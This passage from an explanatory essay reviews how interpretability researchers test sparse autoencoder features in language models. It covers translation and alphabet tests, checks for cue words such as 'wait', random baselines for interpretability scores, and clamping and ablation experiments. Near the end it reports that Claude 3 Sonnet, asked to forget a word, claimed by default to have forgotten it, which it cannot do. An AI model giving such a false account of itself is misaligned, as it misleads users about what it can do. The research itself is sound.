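The obvious explanation is that the feature represents errors in code, but at least two others are worth testing. Most of these mistakes would stop the program with an error message, so the feature might represent the expectation that such a message comes next. The last example in the table is some evidence against this, because Python would run it without an error and print nothing, although the model might still expect a message. The feature might also represent anything odd in code. A program that spells the name `rihgt` everywhere, including in its definition, would test this. It would look odd but run correctly, so a feature for errors should be inactive on it.

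None of this measures the feature's sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues say they have not shown that it covers every kind of error, and they suspect that other features represent other kinds. If the feature is inactive, the program may still be wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), directions in Gemma 2 for incorrect code predicted errors with an F1 score of 0.821, but directions for correct code reached only 0.504.

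The second feature represents addition. It was active on the function name `bar` when the program defined `bar` to add two numbers, but not when the program defined it to multiply them, so the feature can't have been responding to the name. It could still have been responding to a nearby plus sign. Templeton and colleagues therefore wrote a program with two functions, `foo`, which adds, and `goo`, which multiplies, and had `bar` call one of them. The feature was active on `bar` when `bar` called `foo` but not when it called `goo`, although the plus sign was present in both versions. To distinguish the two, the model has to work out which function `bar` calls and what that function does.

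These investigations are persuasive because the texts in each comparison differ so little. However, Templeton and colleagues give only examples for both features and don't report rates. A few well-chosen examples can rule out a simple explanation, but they can't show how often the feature fails.

One could test a feature for inner conflict in the same way. "He wanted to go and he wanted to stay" describes an inner conflict, but changing the second "he" to "she" turns it into a disagreement between two people. The feature should be active on the original sentence and not on the changed one.

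### Changing the language

Translation changes nearly every word of a text but keeps its meaning, so it can test whether a feature depends on particular words. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In all six languages, the Golden Gate feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

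The feature doesn't depend on the English words. But the bridge has a name in every language, and some of these names just spell out the English sounds in another alphabet. A model might learn that several names belong to one object without representing anything abstract. The pictures are better evidence of abstraction, because a photograph of the bridge need not contain its name.

Grammar is a harder test, because languages mark the same distinction in very different ways. English usually forms a plural with "-s", Finnish often uses "-t", and Indonesian can repeat the whole noun. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features for number, gender, tense and other grammatical concepts in 23 languages. They used Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, designed for those 23 languages.

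For each concept and language, they trained a linear classifier on activations from the middle of the model, then estimated which features of a sparse autoencoder most influenced the classifier. They kept the top 32 features for each language and compared the lists. The overlap, meaning the features on both lists as a share of all the features on either, was as high as 50% for some concepts, which for two languages means about 21 of the 32 in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that mark gender. The average overlap between different concepts was 13.9%. Some overlap between concepts is expected, since many languages mark, say, masculine and singular with a single ending.

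Brinkmann and colleagues also removed features to see whether the classifiers depended on them. In Llama, removing every feature listed for at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average performance to 61%. Removing only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages reduced it nearly as much, to 67%. So the classifiers relied mostly on a small number of features shared by many languages, even though Llama was trained mainly on English. The model itself may use the information differently.

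Emotion vectors may also represent their concepts across languages. Sofroniew and colleagues made their vectors from English stories, but when they calculated which output tokens each vector makes more likely, the top five for "surprised" included a Chinese character that means "to shake". *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the calculation on a Gemma model and again found words in other languages, along with emoji and some tokens not obviously related to the emotion. This is weaker evidence than a test on texts in other languages, because it shows which words a vector promotes, not when the vector becomes active.

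### Changing the medium

Drawings written as text provide a further test than translations, because they need not contain any words for the concept. In October 2025, Anthropic described preliminary experiments with ASCII art, which builds pictures out of ordinary characters, and SVG, a format in which code describes an image as circles, curves and other shapes. The researchers gave the model Claude Haiku 3.5 drawings of smiling faces with all comments and labels removed. A feature that was active on descriptions of eyes in several languages was also active on the @ signs that served as eyes in the ASCII face and on the corresponding circles in the SVG code.

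The @ sign did not activate the feature by itself. The feature became active only after the model had read the top of the head, which could be as little as an underscore and a few slashes. In the SVG version, it became active only if there was a circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the drawing, the activation disappeared. The feature therefore seems to respond to a shape's role in a face rather than to the shape itself.

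The model reads from beginning to end, so it can't use anything that comes later to interpret an early shape. In a dog that a person had drawn, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no feature for noses was active. When the researchers moved the nose code after the eye code, a nose feature was active. In another drawing, they moved the curves that formed the dog's mouth, and a feature for mouths was most active on its red collar. The order of information also matters when testing sensitivity in ordinary prose. If a story reveals only in its last line that the narrator is torn, a feature for inner conflict would have to be inactive until then. A researcher who measured it over the opening sentences would mistake a badly chosen test for a failure of the feature.

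Anthropic asked readers to treat the work like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The work dealt mainly with concrete things such as eyes and cats, and left open whether features for more abstract ideas also respond across media. One could test a feature for inner conflict with a drawing of a figure at a fork in the road, but it would be hard to agree on whether the drawing shows it.

### Keeping the wording and changing the meaning

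The opposite test keeps the wording almost constant and changes the meaning. If the feature's activation changes too, the words alone can't explain it. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts where a single number determined how alarming the situation was. In one, a user writes "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with different doses in place of X, and asks for advice. They measured the emotion vectors at the last token before Claude Sonnet 4.5 began its reply.

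The prompts differed only in the dose of the drug, which ranged from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, as The Decoder reports. The usual limit for an adult is about 4,000 milligrams a day, so the highest dose could be fatal. Sofroniew and colleagues found that as the dose rose into the dangerous range, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The user never mentions fear, so the model has to combine the number with information it has learned about the drug.

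But a vector for large numbers would also have become more active. Distinguishing it from a vector for fear requires a prompt in which a larger number is better news, such as how many days of insulin somebody has left. The "afraid" vector should become less active as that number rises. Sofroniew and colleagues used several templates with different quantities, and concluded that the vectors respond to the prompt's meaning rather than to patterns in its words or numbers.

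It is less clear whose fear the vector represents. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that each suggested an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user with no savings who has just received an eviction notice. The vector for the intended emotion was generally active, but the "loving" vector was also active on all twelve, which the researchers connect with the model's tendency to give sympathetic replies. At the point where they measured them, the vectors may reflect the model's upcoming reply as well as the user's situation. A researcher studying inner conflict would similarly have to distinguish a passage about somebody who is torn from a request that gives the model two incompatible instructions.

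### When a label covers more than the feature does

The tests so far mostly involve features that researchers had picked because they looked promising. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested many more, using the fact that Serbians write their language in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text from one alphabet to the other without losing information, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words, grammar and meaning and differ only in their letters.

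Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added a paraphrase of each and an unrelated sentence of similar length. He ran them through the model Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features of a sparse autoencoder were active on the last token. He then compared pairs of texts by the same measure of overlap that Brinkmann and colleagues used. Averaged over all the layers, the results were:

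| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| alphabet only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| language only (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 |
| alphabet, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

The important comparison is between the last two rows. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase have only their meaning in common, but their overlap is three times that of unrelated sentences. At one of the middle layers, about 22 features were active on each text, so an overlap of 0.39 means that about 12 or 13 features are active on both texts, and 0.13 means about 5. It is hard to explain this difference without features that respond to meaning.

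Karne then turned to individual features and their labels. He selected those that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and looked up their labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. A language model had written each label after reading the texts on which the feature was most active. Karne kept the features whose labels described a subject or meaning, and counted how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

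| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin script. For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in three of the versions but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

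Karne acknowledges that the comparison with English exaggerates the problem. He chose features that were active on the English and Russian versions, so they were bound to do better on rewordings of those. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets avoids this bias, because he used neither form of Serbian in the selection. He suspects the training data is the cause. English accounts for 40–45% of the pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for under 0.3%, and Serbians seem to use the Latin alphabet more often online. The miss rates follow the same order, although Karne did not test this explanation directly.

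When Karne checked a sample of the features that had missed, the labels mostly fitted the texts on which those features were most active, so the misses don't seem to come from wrong labels. The results were also almost the same with labels from either of two language models. But the labels don't cover the full range of texts that each feature responds to. "Olympic athletes" is a fair summary of the texts that the labelling model read, and is misleading only if someone takes it to mean athletes in every language.

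A model may register the meaning of a sentence even when the feature being tested is inactive. Karne notes that a more general feature may have been active instead. He also checked only the last token of each sentence, so he would have missed a feature that was active on the skier's name and then stopped. The features active for different forms of a sentence can therefore overlap heavily even if a single feature is often inactive. If a model uses a partly different set of features for each of the four forms, no single feature is its concept of an Olympic athlete.

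Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found a much greater effect of alphabet in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They studied neurons and features that are active mainly for one language. When they converted Hindi and other languages into the Latin alphabet, the converted text shared almost none of these units with the original. For Serbian, however, most of the active features stayed the same when the alphabet changed.

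The two studies measured different things. Verma and colleagues selected features that distinguish one language from another, and these could easily depend on the alphabet. Karne counted all the active features, including those for the subject of the sentence. Serbian readers also see both alphabets every day, whereas a model's training text rarely contains Hindi in the spelling that a conversion program produces. A researcher testing whether a feature for inner conflict is abstract should therefore prefer texts that people really write, or the test will partly measure the effect of unfamiliar spelling.

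Most people find and choose features by their plain English labels. Karne thinks the descriptions from newer natural language autoencoders could, like these labels, be accurate on familiar kinds of text and fail on others. He suggests that labelling systems take their examples from several languages, or flag features that are active on a sentence but not on its translation, though he has not yet tested either remedy.

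## How to rule out words and phrases that accompany the concept

People who notice a mistake halfway through a problem often write "wait". A feature that is active on this word will be active in many passages where somebody goes back and tries something else, whatever the problem is about. It may also be active on translations of those passages, if the model treats the equivalents of "wait" in other languages alike. A researcher could easily label the feature "backtracking", but "wait" is a surface cue, meaning a word, phrase, format or style that often accompanies a concept without being the concept.

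Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features that seem to represent reasoning actually respond to words and phrases that often accompany it. They required a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on text that contains reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on text that has words typical of reasoning but no reasoning, and to change little when the reasoning is reworded. None of the features that went through every test met all three requirements.

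### Choosing the candidates

Ma and colleagues found their candidates by contrast, as earlier researchers had done. They took reasoning texts from two collections, one of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with the reasoning written out. For comparison they used ordinary text, mostly from the web. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded the highest activation that each feature reached in each text. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread $s$ of the activations:

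$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

If a feature averages 6 on reasoning and 4 on ordinary text, with a spread of 2.5, then $d$ is 0.8, which by convention is a large effect. They kept the top 100 features for each configuration, their term for a combination of model, layer and collection. The average $d$ of those features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across configurations in the main experiments.

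These candidates were not very good detectors of reasoning to begin with. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues also ranked features by how often a random reasoning text activates them more strongly than a random ordinary text does. The top 100 averaged only 67%, compared with 50% by chance. The two collections also produced largely different lists of 100 features, with only 11 to 32 in common in the Gemma 3 models. Features for reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists, so the ranking probably reflected much of each collection's own vocabulary and style.

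Before looking at any features, researchers can measure how much the wording of two sets of texts differs by training a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, compared 1,000 solutions that had earned a language model a high reward during training with 1,000 that had earned a low one. Some features of an autoencoder trained on the model's activations separated the two sets, but a classifier of this kind also scored a high-reward solution above a low-reward one 75–83% of the time. A classifier given only the solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether its answer was in a box did so about 70% of the time, though this figure varied widely between parts of the data. Boxed answers appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69%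 of the low-reward ones, so the features may have been detecting finished solutions rather than good reasoning.

This was a small study with single runs, but the check is easy to reuse. Someone looking for a feature for inner conflict could train a word-counting classifier to distinguish stories about people who are torn from the comparison stories. If the classifier can do this using "torn", "but" and "part of her", then a feature that also distinguishes the stories may not represent conflict.

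### Inserting the words into other text

Ma and colleagues tested each candidate directly by adding its favourite words to text that contained no reasoning, a procedure called token injection:

1. They found the single tokens, pairs and triples on which the feature was most active, on average, in the reasoning texts.
2. They inserted a few of these into ordinary texts of 64 tokens: three single tokens, two pairs or one triple. They had eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or using them to replace random words.
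3. They compared the feature's activation on 500 texts with insertions and 500 without, again by Cohen's d.
4. They classified the feature by whichever of the eight methods had the largest effect.

If a feature represents backtracking, putting "wait", "but" and "let" in front of a recipe should have little effect on the feature's activation. For most candidates, insertions like these did have an effect. The table covers the 1,400 candidates in the 14 main configurations, which came from two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1.

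| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Average share of candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| weak | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| negligible | under 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

In their summary, Ma and colleagues say that inserted tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. They also tested eight more configurations, using three more models and two other ways of ranking features. Across all 22 configurations, the range was slightly wider, at 43–96%.

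These totals include weak effects. If activations follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 means that a text with insertions has only about a 56% probability of activating the feature more than a text without them. With 500 texts in each group, chance would produce an increase this large for fewer than one feature in a hundred, even with eight attempts. But a feature that a few words affect this little could still mainly represent something other than those words. In the two older Gemma 2 models, only 1–8% of candidates showed a strong effect.

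The size of the increase also depends on whether one compares averages or medians. For the larger Gemma 3 model at layer 22, with the mathematics problems, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the best insertion and 558 on reasoning, so the inserted tokens closed 94% of the gap. But a few very large activations dominate these averages. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the tokens closed only about a third of the gap between medians.

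A good feature might also fail because it responds reasonably to the inserted words. When a text opens with "Wait, but", somebody is probably about to reconsider, so a feature for backtracking could become active there and inactive once the recipe begins. Ma and colleagues recorded only the highest activation in each text, so they would have counted this as a failure. In the one configuration where they compared the insertion methods, putting tokens at the start had the largest effect for 70% of features. A fairer test would measure the activation again some way after the inserted words.

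Features probably depend on words to different degrees. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) repeated the insertion test on 100 features of the same DeepSeek-trained Llama and compared the results with nonlocality, a score intended to measure how abstract a feature is. Features with higher scores were generally harder to activate with inserted tokens, and their activation was more stable under paraphrase, but the correlation between nonlocality and the insertion results was only moderate (−0.39 to −0.46).

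### Searching for counterexamples

A feature that passes the insertion test may still respond to a longer pattern, such as a style of sentence. Ma and colleagues therefore used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write texts on which the remaining features might fail to track reasoning. They gave it each feature's top tokens and several reasoning texts on which the feature was strongly active, with the activation at every token. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might respond to. In each round, it then wrote five texts that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning texts that kept the meaning but avoided the pattern.

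A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if the feature's activation reached at least half of its maximum on the original texts. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three false alarms and three misses, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged whether the feature represented reasoning.

One feature in the smaller Gemma 3 model was active on a plan to multiply 63 by 4 and then by 100. Gemini guessed that the feature responded to language about handling things one at a time, and wrote a text about packing china in which plates were wrapped "separately" and cups "individually". The feature was strongly active on this text, but inactive on a paraphrase that described shortcuts for multiplying large numbers without that vocabulary.

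Gemini examined 248 features from the main configurations in this way and judged that none of them was a reasoning feature. It was highly confident about 236 of them. It reached the same conclusion about all 126 features from the other eight configurations.

It is less clear what this shows about the features, because a feature could represent reasoning imperfectly and still fail. Suppose a feature misses one paraphrase in ten. Gemini could try up to 50 paraphrases, and even if it didn't target the feature's weaknesses, 50 attempts would have about an 89% chance of producing at least three misses. The feature for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet probably misses some kinds of error, so it might well fail a similar search, but that wouldn't show that it only detects words.

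However, most of the searches were short. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features, and three quarters of those searches ended within two rounds. In each, at least three of the first ten paraphrases failed to activate the feature, and at least three of the first ten other texts activated it. A feature that missed only one paraphrase in ten would rarely fail so quickly. A writer who knew what the features responded to could evidently make them fail easily, but this does not show how often they would fail on texts written without that knowledge.

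Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One false alarm describes tourists who must cross a jungle and then a river to reach a temple. This is a plan, and many people would count planning as reasoning. In another case, the original writer works out what to consider before answering a question about AI, whereas the paraphrase just reports current trends. The paraphrase leaves out the deliberation, so perhaps the feature was correct not to activate. Other counterexamples are much more convincing. For example, the feature did not activate on a paraphrase that still subtracts the 4 stickers Jane gives away from the 7 she started with.

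The results also cover a fairly narrow set of features:

- Ma and colleagues chose candidates by contrast. A feature for reasoning might rank below the top 100 if cue words separate the two kinds of text more sharply. They also point out that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features, none of which would pass alone.
- Most of the dictionaries were small, with 16,384 features, compared with at least a million for Claude 3 Sonnet.
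- Reasoning is a very broad category. It includes arithmetic, planning and deduction, and a model may have no single feature for all of them even if it has one for each.

A larger dictionary may well contain better candidates, but they still need to be tested. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how distinctly the neurons and features of Gemma 2 2B respond to different categories of text. The score is 0 if a unit's activations are distributed identically for every category and 1 if they don't overlap at all. On encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, neurons averaged 0.405, features from a dictionary of about 16,000 averaged 0.621, and features from one of about 65,000 averaged 0.680. But the study did not control for cue words, and a feature for the word "album" would separate entries about music very well. In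 the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the DeepSeek-trained Llama had a dictionary of 65,536 features, and its candidates did no better than the rest.

### Detecting backtracking without "wait"

One way to tell a word detector from an imperfect concept detector is to measure both kinds of failure on a fixed set of texts. Wang and colleagues did this for five narrower kinds of reasoning: explaining a cause, planning, backtracking, following out an assumption, and extending a pattern from examples. They had a language model write 500 passages for each. They used 400 to choose the best feature from each dictionary and kept 100 for testing. They also set a cutoff for each feature, so that it would detect its kind of reasoning in at most 5% of a set of ordinary documents. Only then did they have the model write two new versions of each test passage:

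| Version | Reasoning present | Usual words present | What the feature should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | yes | often | be active |
| cue-free | yes | no | be active |
| cue-only | no | yes | be inactive |

"The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the cue word "wait", which also appears in sentences that involve no backtracking, such as "Please wait by the entrance."

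In passages that showed backtracking without its usual words, the feature from the Mean-Chunk autoencoder, which works on the average activation over a passage, had a detection rate of 66%. The features from the two autoencoders trained on single tokens detected fewer than 5% of these passages. The cutoff allowed for detection in up to 5% of ordinary documents, so these features did no better than expected on text with no backtracking. They seem to detect the usual words rather than backtracking itself. The Mean-Chunk feature missed a third of the passages, as an imperfect concept detector would.

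Some of the gap comes from the design of the test. The model had to remove the words on which the two token-level features had been most active from the cue-free versions, and include them in the cue-only versions. Nobody looked for the words or phrases on which the Mean-Chunk feature depended most. Wang and colleagues defend this design on practical grounds, because someone searching for examples of reasoning wants to find those without the obvious words. But a fair comparison would also require a search for counterexamples to the Mean-Chunk feature.

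The results for all five kinds of reasoning are also less dramatic than the one for backtracking. Wang and colleagues averaged the share of cue-free passages that a feature detected and the share of cue-only passages that it correctly ignored. A feature that was never active would score 50%, because it would detect nothing and ignore everything. The standard token-level autoencoder scored 46.6% and the Temporal one 25.9%, both below that baseline. Three versions of the Joint-Chunk autoencoder, which also works on whole passages, scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, which is above the baseline but far from reliable. On the original passages, where the usual words were often present, the Temporal autoencoder did best.

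The longer span of text does not seem to explain the difference by itself. When Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level features' activations over stretches of 128 tokens and set new cutoffs, the standard autoencoder's rate of false backtracking detections in the cue-only passages fell by 24 percentage points, but its detection rate in the originals fell by 31 points. It seems to matter that the autoencoder learns its features from whole passages.

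### Why a sparsity penalty may favour words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might learn a feature for the cue and miss the concept. They describe the activation on a reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a cue such as "wait", which has strength $a$ and always points in the same direction, $v_1$. The second part represents everything else about the reasoning, such as how the writer phrases it and divides it into steps. It has strength $b$, and $g$ varies at random from text to text, spread evenly over $k-1$ directions perpendicular to the cue and to one another.

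They then assume the best case, in which the autoencoder already has a feature along each of the $k$ directions and only has to set each feature's activation. With the usual sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best solution is to reduce every component by $\lambda/2$ and set any component smaller than that to zero.

The cue is a single large component, so it loses little. The rest of the reasoning consists of many components with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. The more directions there are, the smaller each component becomes, until most of them fall below $\lambda/2$ and disappear. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of the spread-out part that survives, measured by its average squared length, is at most

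$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $u$ is the cutoff $\lambda/2$ divided by the typical size of a component. Suppose $\lambda/b$ is 0.4, so that the cutoff is $0.2b$:

| Directions in the spread-out part ($k-1$) | Typical component | $u$ | Most that can survive | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.2b$ | 1 | 48% | 15% |
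| 100 | $0.1b$ | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 225 | $0.067b$ | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The last column comes from an exact formula in their proof and shows that the bound is quite loose. A cue with the same strength $b$ would keep $0.8b$, or 64% of its squared length, in every row. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the $K$ largest activations. In these, $K$ must grow almost in proportion to the number of directions to preserve a fixed share of the spread-out part.

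Here the cue and the rest of the reasoning are separate parts of the activation, and the penalty favours the cue only because the cue is concentrated in one direction. This differs from absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a general one that includes it.

The weak point of the argument is the assumption that $g$ averages to zero over many texts, which means that the reasoning has no stable direction apart from the cue. If all examples of backtracking shared some component besides the word "wait", the autoencoder would preserve it for the same reason it preserves the cue. The theorem therefore describes what happens if a model represents a concept without a common direction, but does not establish whether models do this. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

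The Mean-Chunk result suggests that the assumption is wrong for backtracking, at least in the model that Wang and colleagues used. One feature could hardly detect two thirds of the cue-free passages if their activations had no direction in common. Averaging over a passage also dilutes single words, so the cue loses much of its advantage. This would explain how a passage-level autoencoder can find backtracking even though the same sparsity leads a token-level one to learn "wait" instead.

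### Comparing with random baselines

These tests take some work, and researchers often report an automatic interpretability score instead. This score measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's machine-written description to predict where else the feature will be active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score shows that a model has learned the concept. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, so the resulting models could not have learned anything. They trained autoencoders on these models' activations and scored 100 features at each layer they studied. The smallest randomized models had relatively low scores, but the largest had scores close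 to those of their trained versions.

They also ran a trained model with its input scrambled, so that each occurrence of a word received a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. The results seem to depend on each word having a consistent vector rather than on anything the model has learned. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find an easily described feature for "wait".

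Heap and colleagues expected the features from trained models to be more abstract, and tried to measure this with entropy. For each feature, they took the texts on which it was most active and worked out what share $p_t$ of the total activation fell on each distinct token $t$:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

With logarithms to base 2, a feature active only on "wait" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy therefore showed a difference between trained and random models that the interpretability scores had not shown.

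A high entropy does not make a feature abstract, though. The model with scrambled input had high entropy at every layer because its features were spread arbitrarily over many tokens. Ma and colleagues used a similar measure, the share of a feature's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. By this measure, the candidates in their main experiments that depended least on a few tokens came from layer 17 of the smaller Gemma 3 model, where the average share was 40%. Yet inserted tokens affected 90% of those candidates. So a feature can be active on many words in normal text and still be easy to activate with three of them.

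Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at random. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the encoder weights, so that chance largely determined when each feature became active. The best restricted version came close to a fully trained autoencoder on three common tests:

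| Test | Fully trained | Best restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a description where a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying texts with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are only partly random. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions, the autoencoder could still learn when to activate each feature, which is what the interpretability score measures. When they fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A direction that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something the autoencoder has learned, whereas two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Fully trained autoencoders also did significantly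 better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues regard their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as proof that autoencoders don't work.

Their test with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, making some features much more common than others. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with room for exactly 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, especially for a concept that seldom comes up.

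An interpretability score can also be high when the description is wrong. Suppose a feature is active on "wait", and a language model describes it as "reconsidering an earlier step". In Korznikov and colleagues' version of the test, the judge is given 50 texts on which the feature is active and 50 random texts on which it is inactive. If most of the first 50 show somebody reconsidering and almost none of the others do, the judge will sort nearly all of them correctly. The feature then gets a high score for a concept it doesn't represent, because random texts rarely include somebody waiting by an entrance. A test for inner conflict should include texts about torn ligaments and conflicting train times, on which the feature should be inactive.

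## How to test whether the feature changes what the model does

A feature can respond to a concept in any wording and still have no effect on what the model writes, because later layers may not use it. Some concepts are even detectable in text without a language model, as *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows for emotions. It used stories from Sofroniew and colleagues, who had told the model not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. The stories could still contain clues, such as a frightened character's shaking hands and pounding heart. The 2026 paper replaced the model's activations with averages of static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. These averages were enough to identify a story's emotion, even on new topics.

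To test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the feature while the model runs and see whether the output changes. A list of word vectors produces no text, so it can't explain why changing a feature changes a model's output.

### Clamping, ablation and attribution

Clamping means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value. An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, so swapping in its reconstruction would change many other things too. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by keeping the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses. If the feature's activation is $f_i$ and they clamp it to $c$, later layers receive

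$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

They did this at every token. They gave $c$ as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the autoencoder's training text, so "5×" means five times that maximum.

Ablating a feature means clamping it to zero, which removes its contribution. Templeton and colleagues ablated features one token at a time and measured how the model's next-token prediction changed.

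If raising the activation of a code error feature makes a model produce an error message, the feature can cause error messages. But it may not have contributed to the error messages the model produced before the intervention. Ablation tests this by removing a feature that was already active. It can miss a real contribution, though, because if two features carry the same information, the model may give the same answer when only one is removed.

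Ablation is also slow, because each feature at each token needs its own run of the model. A prompt of 20 tokens with 300 active features on each would need 6,000 runs. Attribution estimates all these effects much more cheaply. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. For a choice between "sad" and "happy", the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$A_i = f_i \; d_i \cdot \nabla_h \left( z_{\text{sad}} - z_{\text{happy}} \right)$$

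Here $z$ is a logit, and the gradient $\nabla_h$ shows how the gap between the two logits responds to a tiny change in the activation. In an invented example, a feature has an activation of 4, and moving one unit along its direction widens the gap by 0.3. Its attribution is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so removing it should narrow the gap by 1.2, which would divide the odds of "sad" over "happy" by about 3.3. When the feature is actually removed, the gap might narrow by only 0.9, because later layers don't respond linearly to a change this large.

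Subtracting the logit for "happy" also removes irrelevant effects. If a feature makes every emotion word more likely, it raises both logits, so the difference between them changes little.

### Clamping in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the code error feature to 3× on a correct Python function that adds two numbers. When the prompt called the function on 1 and 2, the model normally continued with 3. With the feature clamped, it produced an error message about Python being unable to add two integers.

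They then clamped the feature to −5× on the version with the misspelled variable. The model normally predicted an error, but with the feature clamped it predicted 3, the output the code would have produced without the bug. When they added the symbol that marks a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling, although this depended on details of the prompt.

The invented error message doesn't show what the feature represents, because a feature for "an error message comes next" would have the same effect. The rewritten function is better evidence that the feature represents "errors in code", since the code itself changed, but it is only one example and a rather fragile one.

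Templeton and colleagues tested an addition feature by giving the model a function that multiplied its two inputs and asking for the output on 1 and 2. With the feature clamped to 5×, the model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. Because the explanation changed too, the feature did more than promote the token "3". The feature was also among the ten with the highest attribution when the model had to run code that did add, which is some evidence that the model uses it in normal operation.

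They also tested the inner conflict feature by asking the model to forget a word, which it cannot do. By default, the model claimed to have forgotten the word, and the feature was active just before this answer. When they clamped the feature to 2×, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things.

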